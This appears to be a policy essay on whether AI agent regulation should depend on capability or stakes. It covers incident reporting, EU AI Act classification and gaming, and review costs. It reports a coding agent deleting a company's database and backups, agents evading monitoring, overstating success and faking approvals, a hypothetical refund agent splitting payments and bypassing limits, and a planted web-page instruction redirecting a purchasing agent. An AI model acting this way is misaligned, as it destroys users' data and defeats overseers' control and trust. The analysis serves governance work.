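In April 2026, a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a company that makes software for rental businesses. It did so in nine seconds, with a single call to the company's infrastructure provider, Railway. The founder, who posts as lifeof_jer, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The OECD summary *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the agent had misinterpreted a routine task, and that the deletion caused a 30-hour outage and significant data loss.

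The PocketOS case cannot show on its own which trigger predicts harm better, although people often use such cases against capability triggers because deleting a database takes no special skill. PocketOS's agent ran on Opus 4.6, Anthropic's flagship model at the time, so, like the invented coding agent, it would have had the heavier duties under both triggers.

The agent's authority explains the PocketOS incident better than its capability does, though the comparison is hypothetical. If PocketOS had used a weaker model with the same access, the agent could still have made the dangerous call and might well have misread the task too. If it had kept the same model but required approval for deletions, the agent could not have completed the call alone.

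How a rule defines stakes also matters. Software for rental businesses is not on the EU's list of high-risk uses, so a rule based on that list would not have covered the agent. A scheme that grades each action would probably have caught it, since any sensible scheme would put permanent deletion in a high tier. The grader would also have needed to know that the same call deleted the backups, which determines the action's reversibility score in a scheme like Singapore's.

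When the founder asked for an explanation, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. The founder calls this a confession, though an agent's account of its own behaviour may be unreliable. Still, it suggests that written rules were a poor substitute for withholding the agent's permission. The founder mainly blames failures by two vendors. That may be fair, but a company that has just lost its customers' data has reasons to emphasise other companies' mistakes.

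Less dramatic misbehaviour is fairly common in coding agents. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), Selena Zhang of the research organisation Transluce studied 8,600 real coding sessions. Agents severely evaded monitoring in about 2% of sessions and severely overstated their success in about 2%, though it is unclear how far the two groups overlap. A team that ran 50 sessions a week would expect roughly one of each. Some agents merged code into the main version without authorisation or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved it. The software that handles approvals, rather than the agent, therefore needs to fill in the approval field in a log.

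### What agents' tools let them do

Incident reports cover only agents that went wrong. To see how many agents could do serious damage, Stein examined 177,436 tools published between November 2024 and February 2026 that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. Stein collected 73,338 possible servers (small programs that each offer one or more tools) from public sites such as GitHub, then used a language model to narrow these to 19,388 genuine servers with clearly described tools.

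The same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then sorted each tool by what it lets an agent do. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file, sending an email or making a payment. Fourteen people with postgraduate degrees in machine learning each checked 100 tools and agreed with the model's labels 81% of the time.

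| Type of tool | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | 36.0% | 64.8% |

Only about a third of the tools are action tools, meaning they can change something, but people download them much more often than the rest. Their share of monthly downloads rose from 27% to 65% over the period. Downloads are only a rough guide to use, because someone can install a tool that no agent ever calls. Stein also had download figures for only 3,854 of the servers, and the sample leans towards software developers trying things out.

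About 14% of the tools support finance and business management, according to UK AISI's *How are AI Agents used?*, a summary of the same study. Servers that can make payments grew from 46 in January 2025 to more than 1,200 a year later. Many of them handle cryptocurrency, where a mistaken transfer may be irreversible. The refund agent is invented, but it belongs to a fast-growing group.

Stein also estimated the stakes of each tool, using a US survey that asks workers how their decisions usually affect other people or their employer. Each occupation gets a score from 0 to 100, and each tool gets the score of the occupation it supports. Most action tools fall in the medium-stakes range, from 50 to 75, because they support jobs such as managing computer systems.

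Scoring tools by their usual results works for a broad survey of the market, but it would be a poor trigger for duties because accountability rules mostly address unusual results. A database management tool might get a medium score because administrators' decisions rarely cause disasters, yet PocketOS lost its data through a routine administrative function. A good trigger would have to be based on the worst thing the tool can do with its permissions.

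The study does not match tools to the models that used them, so it cannot show whether frontier agents have more dangerous tools than weaker agents. But it undermines the idea of using capability as a proxy for authority, because the protocol is the same for every model and anyone can connect a weak model to a payment tool.

### Why the public record features so many frontier agents

Nearly all the well-documented incidents involve models from a few leading companies, partly because those companies keep detailed transcripts and have the staff and computing power to search them. They also run unusually dangerous tests. Hardly anyone turns off a small, weak model's safeguards and gives it 30 hours to break into a network, so almost all the incidents from such tests will involve frontier models.

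The state laws add to the imbalance because they require only frontier developers to report serious incidents. Even developers don't disclose everything willingly. Pat Ryan, one of two members of Congress who asked OpenAI about similar cases after the Hugging Face incident, said the company refused to answer. Fortune reports that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, asked whether the episode proved the need for mandatory disclosure.

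Uneven disclosure could make the public record misleading. Suppose frontier agents cause 100 serious incidents in a year and weaker agents cause 400. If developers disclose 60% of the first group and deployers disclose 5% of the second, the public would know about 60 incidents with frontier agents and 20 with weaker ones. Frontier agents would appear to cause three-quarters of serious incidents when they caused a fifth. The real disclosure rates are unknown, so the bias could be much smaller or larger than in this example.

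METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* shows the same problem on a smaller scale. It includes 18 incidents from METR's own evaluations, and 21 of its 24 public cases come from Anthropic's system cards. That share probably reflects how much Anthropic publishes more than how Claude behaves. METR notes that none of the agents effectively disabled monitors or erased evidence, so routine monitoring could catch every incident. However, an agent that did erase the evidence would be unlikely to appear on the list.

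Reports from users avoid the dependence on developers. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 of them from sites such as GitHub and Hacker News. A language model sorted the reports by type and severity, and nobody has verified the events:

| Severity | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible, with no real damage | 1,468 | 40.7% |
| Minor, with a recoverable loss | 1,373 | 38.1% |
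| Significant, with a real cost to recover | 618 | 17.1% |
| Severe, with irreversible or critical harm | 121 | 3.4% |
| Unrated | 27 | 0.7% |

About 17% of the reports involve destructive actions, and 6.6% involve unauthorised access, the type of harm behind the best-known frontier incidents. This suggests that in everyday use agents more often damage what they already have access to than break into something new. But the collection is also biased. Programmers post on these sites much more than retailers do, strange or infuriating failures attract more posts than dull ones, and popular models get more complaints because more people use them.

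### Reporting beyond frontier models

In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (October 2026), a response to New York's RAISE Act, J. Nathan Matias and Baobao Zhang argue that incident reporting should cover much more than frontier developers. They say that thresholds for training compute cannot account for agents, and that better criteria would consider an agent's autonomy, tools and deployment setting. They note that researchers have shown that freely available models can power self-spreading malware.

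Open models also weaken the case for making developers the main source of reports. Anyone can download such a model and run it on their own computers, where its developer can't see what it does. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, from the company that trains a model to the one that uses an agent. If the refund agent ran on an open model and paid thousands of false claims, only the retailer could report it.

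The obvious objection is that a regulator that received every user report from every company would have trouble finding the important ones, since almost four in five of the user reports describe negligible or minor harm. A severity threshold would remove most of the reports. Matias and Zhang also propose infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper, common standards for reports and investigations, and strong rules on conflicts of interest, since companies have reasons to keep quiet. They add that training can give models an incentive to mislead investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to prevent this.

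Their strongest argument is about evidence. If only frontier developers have to report serious harm, regulators cannot learn whether weaker agents cause it too, and they might take the lack of reports as proof that weaker agents are safe.

### The missing comparison

Nobody seems to have compared agent incidents by both capability and authority. That would require records of the model version, the permissions and approval settings at the time, and the loss. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that companies keep activity logs, documentation of the system and its access, and information about its tools, and give them to investigators on request. Regulators would also need to know how many similar actions went well. A list of incidents would show five wrongful payments whether they were out of ten thousand or a million, although the first rate is a hundred times the second.

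Companies tend to give their strongest models the most authority. If those agents caused the most harm, it would be hard to tell, even from complete records, whether the cause was their capability or their permissions. An investigator would have to compare strong and weak models with the same permissions, and the same model with narrow and broad permissions.

A controlled test could do this without waiting for accidents. A tester could build four versions of the refund agent in a simulated shop, each pairing a small or frontier model with a refund limit of 50 or 2,000 euros. All four would receive the same mix of honest and fraudulent claims. The models should come from one developer and have similar training, to avoid the problem with Gray Swan's ranking. If losses changed much more with the limit than with the model, that would support a stakes trigger for this kind of work.

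The tester should then repeat the experiment with a deliberate gap in the limits, such as a second route to the payment system that the agents are not supposed to use. If only the frontier model used the gap, the results would support the main argument for capability triggers, that permissions understate what a strong agent can do. If the small model used the gap about as often, regulators would have little reason to exempt simple agents from checks on their limits.

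## The incentive to present an agent as simple

Any rule that exempts simple agents from stricter requirements gives companies a reason to make their agents look simple. Most classifications start from the company's own description of its agent, so companies rarely need to tamper with the model.

Suppose a software company sells an agent that reads job applications and ranks the candidates. Recruitment is on the EU's list of high-risk uses, so the company should build logging, oversight and documentation into the product. It could instead call the agent a "filing assistant" and leave these out. This would be under-classification, or placing an agent in a lighter tier of duties than the facts warrant. The company might not consider this dishonest, since the agent does file applications.

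### When under-classification pays

A company that cares only about money gains from under-classification when

K > m + pF

where K is the compliance cost it saves, m is the cost of the disguise, p is the chance that an authority detects and punishes it, and F is the penalty. The disguise might consist of new brochures, a lawyer's opinion and an approval button that nobody looks at before clicking.

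As an illustration, let K be 400,000 euros, m 20,000 euros and p 2 percent. The penalty deters the company only if

F > (K − m) / p = 380,000 / 0.02 = 19 million euros

If the chance of punishment rose to 10 percent, a penalty of 3.8 million euros would be enough. Narrowing the cost gap between the tiers would also lower the penalty needed. If the heavier tier cost only 100,000 euros more than the lighter one, the penalty would need to exceed 4 million euros.

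The formula assumes that a company never has to comply, even if it is caught. In practice the authority would also make it meet the duties it had avoided, so the company keeps the saving only if it isn't caught. This lowers the required penalty only slightly, to 18.6 million euros. The length of time the company sells the agent has a larger effect. If the chance of being caught is 2 percent a year and the company sells the agent for five years, the overall chance is about 9.6 percent, and a penalty of around 4 million euros would deter it from avoiding a one-off cost of 400,000 euros. If the cost recurs every year, the company's savings grow along with its chance of being caught.

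Lost customers and lawsuits also deter companies, and many would comply without any threat. Others under-classify their agents because they have misread the rule or never heard of it, and a larger fine does little to prevent that.

### What the EU could fine

Article 6(3) of the EU's AI Act lets a provider decide that a system is exempt from high-risk status even if the Act lists its use as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 80* page describes the procedure for checking these decisions. If a national authority finds that the system is high-risk, it orders the provider to meet the requirements for high-risk systems by a deadline. The provider faces a fine if it misses the deadline or if it misclassified the system to avoid the requirements.

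A provider that made an honest mistake can therefore correct it without a fine under this article. This is fair, but the authority then has to prove a motive before it can punish a provider that complies when caught. If authorities could prove the motive in only a quarter of detected cases, the penalty in the example would have to be four times as large, or 76 million euros.

Article 80 refers to the fines in Article 99 without saying which of its three levels applies. The natural reading is the middle level, which covers breaches of a high-risk provider's obligations, because the provider of a misclassified system will usually have breached several of them. INNOQ's *Article 99*, a summary by a software consultancy, gives the maximum at this level as 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. The higher amount applies to large companies and the lower to small and medium-sized firms,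 as the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XII* shows. The 2026 amendments extended the lower maximum to "small mid-caps", which the law firm Steptoe describes as companies with fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to 150 million euros or a balance sheet of up to 129 million.

With the same illustrative saving of 380,000 euros for every company, the maximum fine would deter only if the chance of punishment exceeded the figure in the last column:

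| Company | Yearly turnover | Maximum fine | Chance of punishment needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small firm | €20 million | €0.6 million | 63% |
| Small mid-cap | €120 million | €3.6 million | 11% |
| Larger company | €300 million | €15 million | 2.5% |
| Multinational | €5 billion | €150 million | 0.25% |

The first row exaggerates the problem, because a small firm can use simplified documents and would probably save less by cheating. If it saved 80,000 euros after paying for the disguise, the chance of being caught needed to deter it would fall to 13 percent. But authorities rarely impose the maximum fine, and the Act requires member states to consider the economic viability of smaller firms when they set penalties. The fines could plausibly deter a multinational even if inspections were rare, but deterring a small firm depends mostly on how likely it is to be caught.

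The position is clearer for companies that build an agent on their own general-purpose model. The EU's AI Office supervises most of them, and under the amended Act any infringement by these companies falls in the middle level of fines. The AI Office can also inspect their premises and order them to keep documents, and it can act against an infringement up to five years after it ends. These powers raise p as well as F.

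None of this will matter for recruitment agents until December 2027, when the high-risk rules start to apply to listed uses.

### Sharp thresholds and gradual scales

Suppose a regulator scores agents from 0 to 100 on a hacking test, and a score of 50 or more brings duties that cost the agent's company an extra 400,000 euros. If the company can lower the score by one point for 25,000 euros, then, ignoring penalties, it would save money by disguising any agent less than 16 points above the threshold. An agent that scores 51 is hardly better at hacking than one that scores 49, but its company could avoid the 400,000 euros by hiding the difference.

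If the duties instead grow gradually, with the cost rising by 8,000 euros a point between 25 and 75, the most capable agents still have duties costing 400,000 euros. Hiding one point saves only 8,000 euros and costs 25,000, so no company would do it. But if hiding a point cost only 5,000 euros, a company would gain 3,000 euros from every point it hid between 75 and 25. It would then hide as many as it could, whereas under the sharp threshold it would stop just below 50.

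A gradual scale also makes cheating harder to spot. With a sharp threshold, an authority can look for a suspicious cluster of agents scoring just below it. And many duties can't be increased gradually. A company can review 10 or 20 percent of an agent's actions, but it either commissions an independent audit or doesn't.

Carmakers in Japan responded strongly to sharp cut-offs in fuel economy standards. The standards were easier for heavier cars and changed in steps, so a carmaker could get an easier target by adding a little weight. In *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, Koichiro Ito and James Sallee (2018) found more cars just past the cut-offs than they would have expected without the steps. They estimated that the rule made about 10 percent of vehicles heavier, by around 110 kilograms on average. A smooth slope would still have given carmakers an incentive to add weight, but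 it would have spread that incentive across all cars instead of concentrating it near the cut-offs.

Something similar has happened with AI chips. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that combined high processing power with a data transfer speed of at least 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia responded with the A800, which had the same processing power as its restricted A100 chip but was legal to export because it transferred only 400 gigabytes a second. A year later the government stopped using transfer speed as a test, and the new rule covered the A800 too.

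Neither case involved false reporting, since the cars were heavier and the chips did transfer data more slowly. Whether such a redesign is a problem depends on what the rule measures. A retailer that cuts its refund agent's limit from 2,000 euros to 499 to stay below a threshold of 500 has reduced the damage the agent can do, so the rule has worked. But if a developer trims a model's training compute to stay below a threshold and compensates with better training methods, the model may be just as dangerous as before.

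### A modest description

The cheapest disguise is a modest description. Article 6(3) allows one for systems that only do minor work within a listed use, and the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 explain where the limits are. A system must meet at least one of four conditions:

| Condition | Could qualify | Would not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| It performs a narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Ranking applications, or marking documents as more or less useful |
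| It improves finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed decision | Replacing the decision with a substantially different one |
| It detects patterns in past decisions | Comparing completed benefit checks with earlier ones, for quality control | Proposing outcomes in live cases |
| It prepares for an assessment | Finding the laws and guidance an official needs | Recommending an outcome in a particular case |

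The Commission wants these conditions read narrowly, and a provider cannot rely on a general argument that its system is harmless. The exemption also excludes any system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate, for example, their reliability, health or performance at work. The "filing assistant" would fail both tests because it ranks applicants and uses their personal data to evaluate them. A filing assistant that only converted applications to text and removed duplicates might qualify.

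A provider that uses the exemption must write down its reasons before selling the system, including why the use is on the list, which condition applies and why the system does not profile anyone. It must show this assessment to the authorities on request and register the system in an EU database, which authorities can search for suspicious claims and customers can check before they buy.

The registration duty nearly disappeared during negotiations over the 2026 amendments. Negotiators reinstated it in May, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*, and the final text kept it but shortened the form. The European Union deleted two items, including a short summary of the grounds for treating the system as not high-risk. An entry still names the condition the provider relies on, but a rejected applicant or a journalist can no longer read why the provider thinks it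 applies. The change saves providers very little work, because they still have to write the full assessment. It also makes outsiders less likely to spot a bad argument, which lowers p.

The bigger gap is that these safeguards apply only to a provider that accepts that its system has a listed use and then claims the exemption. A provider that says its product has nothing to do with recruitment does not have to register it or write an assessment. Authorities can still pursue the provider under their general powers, but they cannot use the database to find it.

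The draft guidelines limit such denials by counting advertising as part of a system's intended purpose. The Commission also wants any limits on use to be clear, concrete and consistent across all of a provider's documents. An authority could therefore compare the "filing assistant" label with the company's own product demonstrations.

The 2026 amendments give providers another reason to write disclaimers. When a customer turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one, the original provider normally has to share technical documentation, known weaknesses and access for testing. It can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may make such a change. This exemption makes sense for a company that sells a simple tool and cannot control what buyers do with it. But it also lets a company avoid the duty by presenting its product as unsuitable for serious uses, even if it expects some customers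 to ignore the warning.

### Approvers, split workflows and weakened versions

The second way to make an agent look simple is to add a person who approves its decisions. Human approval does not take a system off the EU's list, but the European Commission accepts that the way people work with a system can help to show that the system's own task is procedural or preparatory. A recruiter's role helps to show this if the recruiter reads every application and the agent only checks the recruiter's finished notes for contradictions, but not if the agent ranks the candidates and the recruiter clicks "approve".

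A company can also divide one agent into several smaller ones, each with a minor task. The draft guidelines address this by having linked agents assessed together. One of these agents keeps its exemption only if it is genuinely separable from the others and its results do not feed into the decision, so an agent that extracts facts for a shortlist would lose its exemption.

This should work when one company sells all the parts. It is harder to apply if an employer buys them from several suppliers, none of which sells a complete recruitment system. The employer may then become the provider of the combined system, with duties it did not expect and without the documents it needs to meet them. If the suppliers ruled out high-risk uses in advance, they may not have to help.

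The guidelines are still a draft. The consultation ended on 23 July 2026, and the Commission has said it will adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to the compliance vendor Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*. The Commission does not appear to have done so as of early December. Companies that would have to reclassify their products have an interest in softer wording, so the details could still change.

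A company's fourth option is to submit a weakened version of its agent for testing. The draft guidelines do not address this because the EU's list is based on a system's purpose, so a recruitment agent stays on it whatever its test score. Weakened versions matter when requirements depend on an agent's measured capability. According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the developer of a general-purpose model could be fined up to 3 percent of turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, for breaking the Act's rules or withholding requested information.

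In the best-known case of this kind, Volkswagen equipped about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. The official test had accurately measured emissions in the laboratory, but researchers at West Virginia University uncovered the problem by measuring them during ordinary driving.

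AI companies have tested one version of a model and released another. In the case that attracted the most attention, the developer wanted a higher score. In April 2025, Meta entered a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in LMArena, a public ranking based on users' votes, and it came second. The version Meta had released to the public ranked 32nd when LMArena added it. A developer that wanted a lower score could likewise submit a weaker version than the one it releases.

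Regulators can make it harder to test one model and deploy another by recording a digital fingerprint of the exact model file they test and requiring the deployed agent's logs to show the same one. Any change would then need an explanation. A fingerprint would not expose a model that behaves differently when it detects a test, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did in emissions tests, so regulators would also need to check how the agent performs in ordinary use.

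### New York's hiring law

New York City has tried a rule that leaves companies to decide whether it covers them. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that use automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission a yearly bias audit, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. It covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. The city's rules interpret this narrowly to mean that a tool's output must be the only factor, count for more than any other factor, or overrule a conclusion that people reached in another way.

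An employer can therefore avoid being covered by the law by saying that its recruiters consider the tool's score along with everything else. Outsiders can hardly check this, because it depends on what recruiters are thinking when they decide.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents, as a job applicant might. The investigators found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have decided that their tools were outside the definition. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance" because they cannot tell from a missing report which explanation is right.

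The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the law's enforcement in December 2025. The city agency responsible had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. If all 17 were real violations and included the agency's case, the agency had found about 6 percent of them.

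The agency relied mainly on complaints, and it received only two in two years. Applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool they do not know exists, and the law relies on the employer to tell them. People who did call the city's helpline might not have reached the right office, since it misdirected 75 percent of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools.

The fine is up to 500 dollars for the first violation and up to 1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. A year of use without an audit could therefore cost an employer nearly 550,000 dollars. If the chance of punishment were 2 percent, the expected cost would be about 11,000 dollars, and an employer would save money by skipping a 20,000-dollar audit. Both the 2 percent and the price of the audit are illustrative, but the Comptroller's findings make it unlikely that the real chance was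 much higher.

The EU's rules are better designed in one respect, since having a human reviewer does not affect whether a system is on the list. But the provider still makes the first decision, and national authorities could repeat the New York agency's mistake of waiting for complaints. A random check of job advertisements and the software behind them would probably find more than complaints would.

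### Tesla's driving software

A company can also reduce its reporting duties with a defensible classification. California requires companies that test autonomous cars on public roads to report crashes and to publish how often a human driver had to take over. These requirements start at Level 3 of the industry's six-level scale, where the car drives itself under some conditions. They don't apply at Level 2, where the system steers and brakes but the driver has to supervise it constantly.

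Tesla told California's Department of Motor Vehicles in 2020 that its new software for city streets was a Level 2 system. It reported no autonomous miles in the state that year. Waymo, which classified its cars as autonomous, reported about 629,000 miles and 21 occasions when a driver took over. The public could therefore study Waymo's record but not Tesla's, even though Tesla was giving its software to ordinary customers.

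Tesla was selling the same software as "Full Self-Driving", and its chief executive, Elon Musk, was predicting full autonomy soon. A 2021 department memo records that Tesla's head of Autopilot software said Musk's prediction did not match engineering reality. So Tesla's engineers and lawyers described the product modestly to the regulator, while its advertising made the product sound more capable.

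Tesla's modest description of its system was probably accurate, since drivers did have to supervise the car and the automation levels depend partly on the role the manufacturer gives the driver. The case is therefore weak evidence of deception about the classification. But some drivers plainly did not pay attention, and the case does show that a rule based on autonomy can fail to cover a system used on public roads because its manufacturer keeps a person nominally in charge.

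In June 2021 the US federal road safety regulator ordered manufacturers to report serious crashes involving Level 2 systems as well as more autonomous ones. This made the distinction between them less important, because Tesla then had to report those crashes whatever it called its software, although the rules for Level 2 were lighter.

### The pressure to exaggerate

In 2022 the department accused Tesla of misleading customers with its advertising, and in December 2025 it adopted a judge's finding that Tesla had done so. Tesla avoided a suspension of its sales licence by dropping the name "Autopilot" from its marketing in the state. The department did not use the advertising to move the software to a higher level.

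Customers and investors pay more for impressive agents than for simple ones, and some companies have hidden human workers to make a product look more autonomous. In January 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission found that Presto Automation had claimed its voice system for drive-through restaurants eliminated human order-taking, although people had to help with the vast majority of orders. Nate, a shopping app company, had raised more than 40 million dollars when US prosecutors charged its founder with fraud in April 2025. They alleged that he had told investors the app completed more than 90 percent of purchases automatically, when the true rate was effectively zero and contractors in the Philippines did the work.

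A regulator can use these claims as evidence. If the maker of the recruitment agent tells investors that it "replaces your screening team" and tells the regulator that the agent only files applications, at least one statement is misleading. The company then has to admit either that it under-classified the agent or that it misled its investors. A regulator could make such comparisons easier by requiring companies to attach their current advertising and investor presentations to each classification. This would cost almost nothing, because the documents already exist.

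Sales claims are better evidence of an agent's purpose than of its capability. A brochure that recommends an agent for screening applicants shows that the seller intends that use, even if the agent does it badly. But a regulator that believed Nate's alleged claims about automation would have classified a group of contractors as a highly autonomous agent. When a seller makes claims about an agent's capability, regulators should test them.

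Frontier developers probably feel the most pressure to exaggerate their models' abilities, because high test scores help sell the models. A low hacking score, for example, could put off customers who want a model to secure their software. Developers should therefore be less willing to under-report general ability than compliance costs alone would suggest. The pressure is weaker for abilities that few customers want, such as help with biological weapons.

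An online retailer is under hardly any of this pressure, because it sells laptops, not agents, and its customers do not care how sophisticated the refund software is. It might boast to shareholders about how many claims the agent settles without staff, but it has no product brochure for the agent. A stakes rule that covers deployers therefore needs evidence from the agent's permissions and logs, since regulators may have little advertising to compare with the company's description.

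### Gaming a stakes trigger

Whether New York's law and the EU's list cover a system depends on how a company uses it, so the evidence on gaming is largely about rules based on stakes. Basing requirements on stakes instead of capability would change which facts companies have an incentive to distort.

Limits based on amounts of money are an obvious target for evasion. American banks must report cash transactions above 10,000 dollars, and some customers began splitting large deposits to avoid a report. Congress made this a crime in 1986. If refunds above 500 euros needed approval, the refund agent could pay the customer with the broken laptop 1,400 euros in payments of 499, 499 and 402. An agent instructed to settle claims quickly might find this method without anyone at the retailer planning it, and a capable agent would be more likely to. A limit on the total paid for each order would prevent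 it.

The retailer could also replace large refunds with store credit and argue that the agent no longer pays out money. Or it could remove the agent's access to the payment system and have it send "recommendations" to a small program that pays every one of them. The agent would formally have no permission to pay, but its recommendations would have the same effect. A rule therefore has to account for what follows automatically from an agent's output, as the EU's draft guidelines do for linked agents.

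Companies can also easily overstate how reversible an agent's actions are. The software company behind the coding agent could put deletions in a light tier because it keeps backups, even if it has never tried to restore one. PocketOS lost its backups in the same call that deleted its database. A company that relies on backups for a lighter classification should have to show when it last successfully restored data from them.

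Most of these tricks leave clearer traces than a hidden ability does. Finding out what a model can really do takes expert testers, a large token budget and perhaps permission to train it. But an inspector can check whether the refund agent's real limit is 500 euros by asking the payment provider for the total refunded on each order and looking for anything larger.

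## Rules that use both capability and stakes

A rule triggered only by capability misses the refund agent, and one triggered only by stakes misses what the research assistant could do beyond its permissions. Companies also have reasons to distort both measures. Using both should leave fewer gaps, but each duty must still do enough good to justify its burden, and a short formula gives a way to check whether it does.

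### When a review is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that an action goes wrong, s the loss if it does, r the share of that loss that a review would prevent, and k the cost of the review. Reviewing the action is worthwhile when

r × p × s > k

Suppose the refund agent is about to pay 2,000 euros and gets 1% of such claims wrong. A check by an employee costs 5 euros and prevents 80% of the loss. On average the check saves 0.8 × 0.01 × 2,000 = 16 euros, so it is worth doing. It would save only 1.20 euros on a refund of 150 euros, and it breaks even at 625 euros.

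This is a version of a standard model of costs and losses. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) gives the simplest case, in which review prevents the whole loss. A 30% chance of a fault then justifies a review that costs 20% of the loss, but not one that costs 40%. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives an equivalent rule that allows for errors reviewers miss, and concludes that no single confidence threshold suits every kind of data. The same goes for agents, as these illustrative figures show:

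| Action | p | s | r | k | Average saving from a review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund agent pays a large claim | 1% | €2,000 | 0.8 | €5 | €16 |
| Research assistant delivers a summary | 5% | €20 | 0.5 | €10 | €0.50 |
| Coding agent changes the production system | 0.5% | €200,000 | 0.6 | €60 | €600 |

The research assistant makes the most mistakes, but its summaries are the only actions here not worth reviewing. Reviewing the coding agent's work saves the most, even though that agent makes the fewest mistakes.

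The loss s has to include harm to outsiders. A retailer that wrongly refuses a claim for 1,400 euros keeps the money, so its own accounts would show no loss. Companies left to themselves will therefore review too little, which is a good reason to have a rule.

The formula also treats each action separately, although one mistake can lead to many. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, describe a purchasing agent that reads an instruction, planted in a supplier's web page, to ignore a rival's prices. The agent then places forty overpriced orders before the monthly review. In their model, errors cost more when a larger share of actions goes unreviewed. For the 150-euro refund, where the expected loss is 30% of the cost of review, their illustrative settings would favour reviewing about 22% of claims. This result depends heavily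 on their assumption that an error is two and a half times as costly when nobody reviews anything. If it were only twice as costly, the best choice would be no review. Darapaneni and colleagues say that nobody has estimated these quantities for a real agent.

### Where capability enters

Capability affects p, s and r, although it is not itself in the formula. A more competent agent should make fewer mistakes, which lowers p, though perhaps by less than test scores suggest. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks. It measured how consistent agents' results were when they repeated a task, how well they handled faults and reworded instructions, and how well they predicted their own failures. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose much faster than reliability. A regulator should therefore estimate p from an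 agent's record at its job rather than its benchmark score.

Capability can also raise s if the agent can get around its limits. Suppose the retailer moves the refund agent to a frontier model and the error rate halves to 0.5%. But in one of every ten errors, the agent now finds a second route to the payment system and loses 20,000 euros. The average loss per error rises from 2,000 euros to 3,800, so the expected loss per claim falls only from 20 euros to 19.

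An employee who approves refunds can't stop a payment that never reaches the approval screen, so in this example the value of the employee's check falls from 16 euros to 7.20, even though the agent is about as dangerous as before. When an agent can escape its limits, the retailer would do better to test those limits and log every payment at the point where the money leaves than to add more approvals.

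Finally, competence can lower r, because reviewers pay less attention to an agent that is nearly always right.

### A baseline for every agent, with additions by stakes

The simplest combined design is the "baseline plus" approach from the NTIA's consultation. It requires a basic log and adds further duties for actions with higher stakes, such as approval, fuller records or written reasons. The log also covers capable agents and may reveal abilities that testing missed.

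*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system of this kind for running scientific computing jobs. Its agents can read data and edit files in the user's own folders without asking. They need approval to make riskier changes elsewhere and each time they submit a job. The developers would drop the approval requirement for a class of actions, such as resubmitting a job after a repair, only with evidence that the agent performs those actions reliably without human correction.

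The weakness of this design is that it doesn't require anyone to look for dangers beforehand. If the research assistant did something harmful with a badly built website, the log would help to explain it only afterward.

### The heavier of two tiers

A regulator could instead give each agent one tier for capability and another for stakes, then apply the stricter of the two. A low rating on one measure then can't cancel a high rating on the other, as it can when a rule adds scores. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a weighted score of up to 38 points, based on an agent's impact, autonomy and access to tools. Tool access contributes at most 8 points and the middle tier starts at 15.2, so an agent with the riskiest tools stays in the lightest tier if its owner rates its impact low enough. Rabanser and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping safety out of their overall reliability score,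 since an average would hide the risk from an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores an agent from 1 to 3 on each of twelve properties. A single 3 puts the agent in the top tier, where the controls include outside validation, continuous monitoring and reports to regulators. Even the lowest tier includes audit logs. One example, a decision-support system, averages only 1.42 but goes into the top tier because it handles regulated data. The twelve properties cover autonomy, authority and stakes but not tested capability, which a regulator would have to add.

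Scoring more properties puts more agents in the top tier. If every property had an independent 10% chance of scoring 3, 19% of agents would reach the top tier with two properties and 72% with twelve. Liu and colleagues score seven typical agents and put four in the top tier, three in the middle and none in the lowest, although one of the seven is a coding tool that only suggests completions.

A single score can also be wrong. Under the framework, agents that can fully execute transactions score 3 for authority, but its sample transaction agent, a type designed to make purchases and payments, scores 1 and lands in the middle tier. The refund agent could land in the middle or the top tier, depending on whether the scorer followed the definition or the example. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that scoring is subjective.

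The EU's AI Act also uses both measures but never compares them, so it is not a rule of this kind. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) concludes that the Act does not suit agents, partly because it focuses on components instead of how agents operate in real settings, and because it spreads responsibility over many parties.

### Capability as a ceiling

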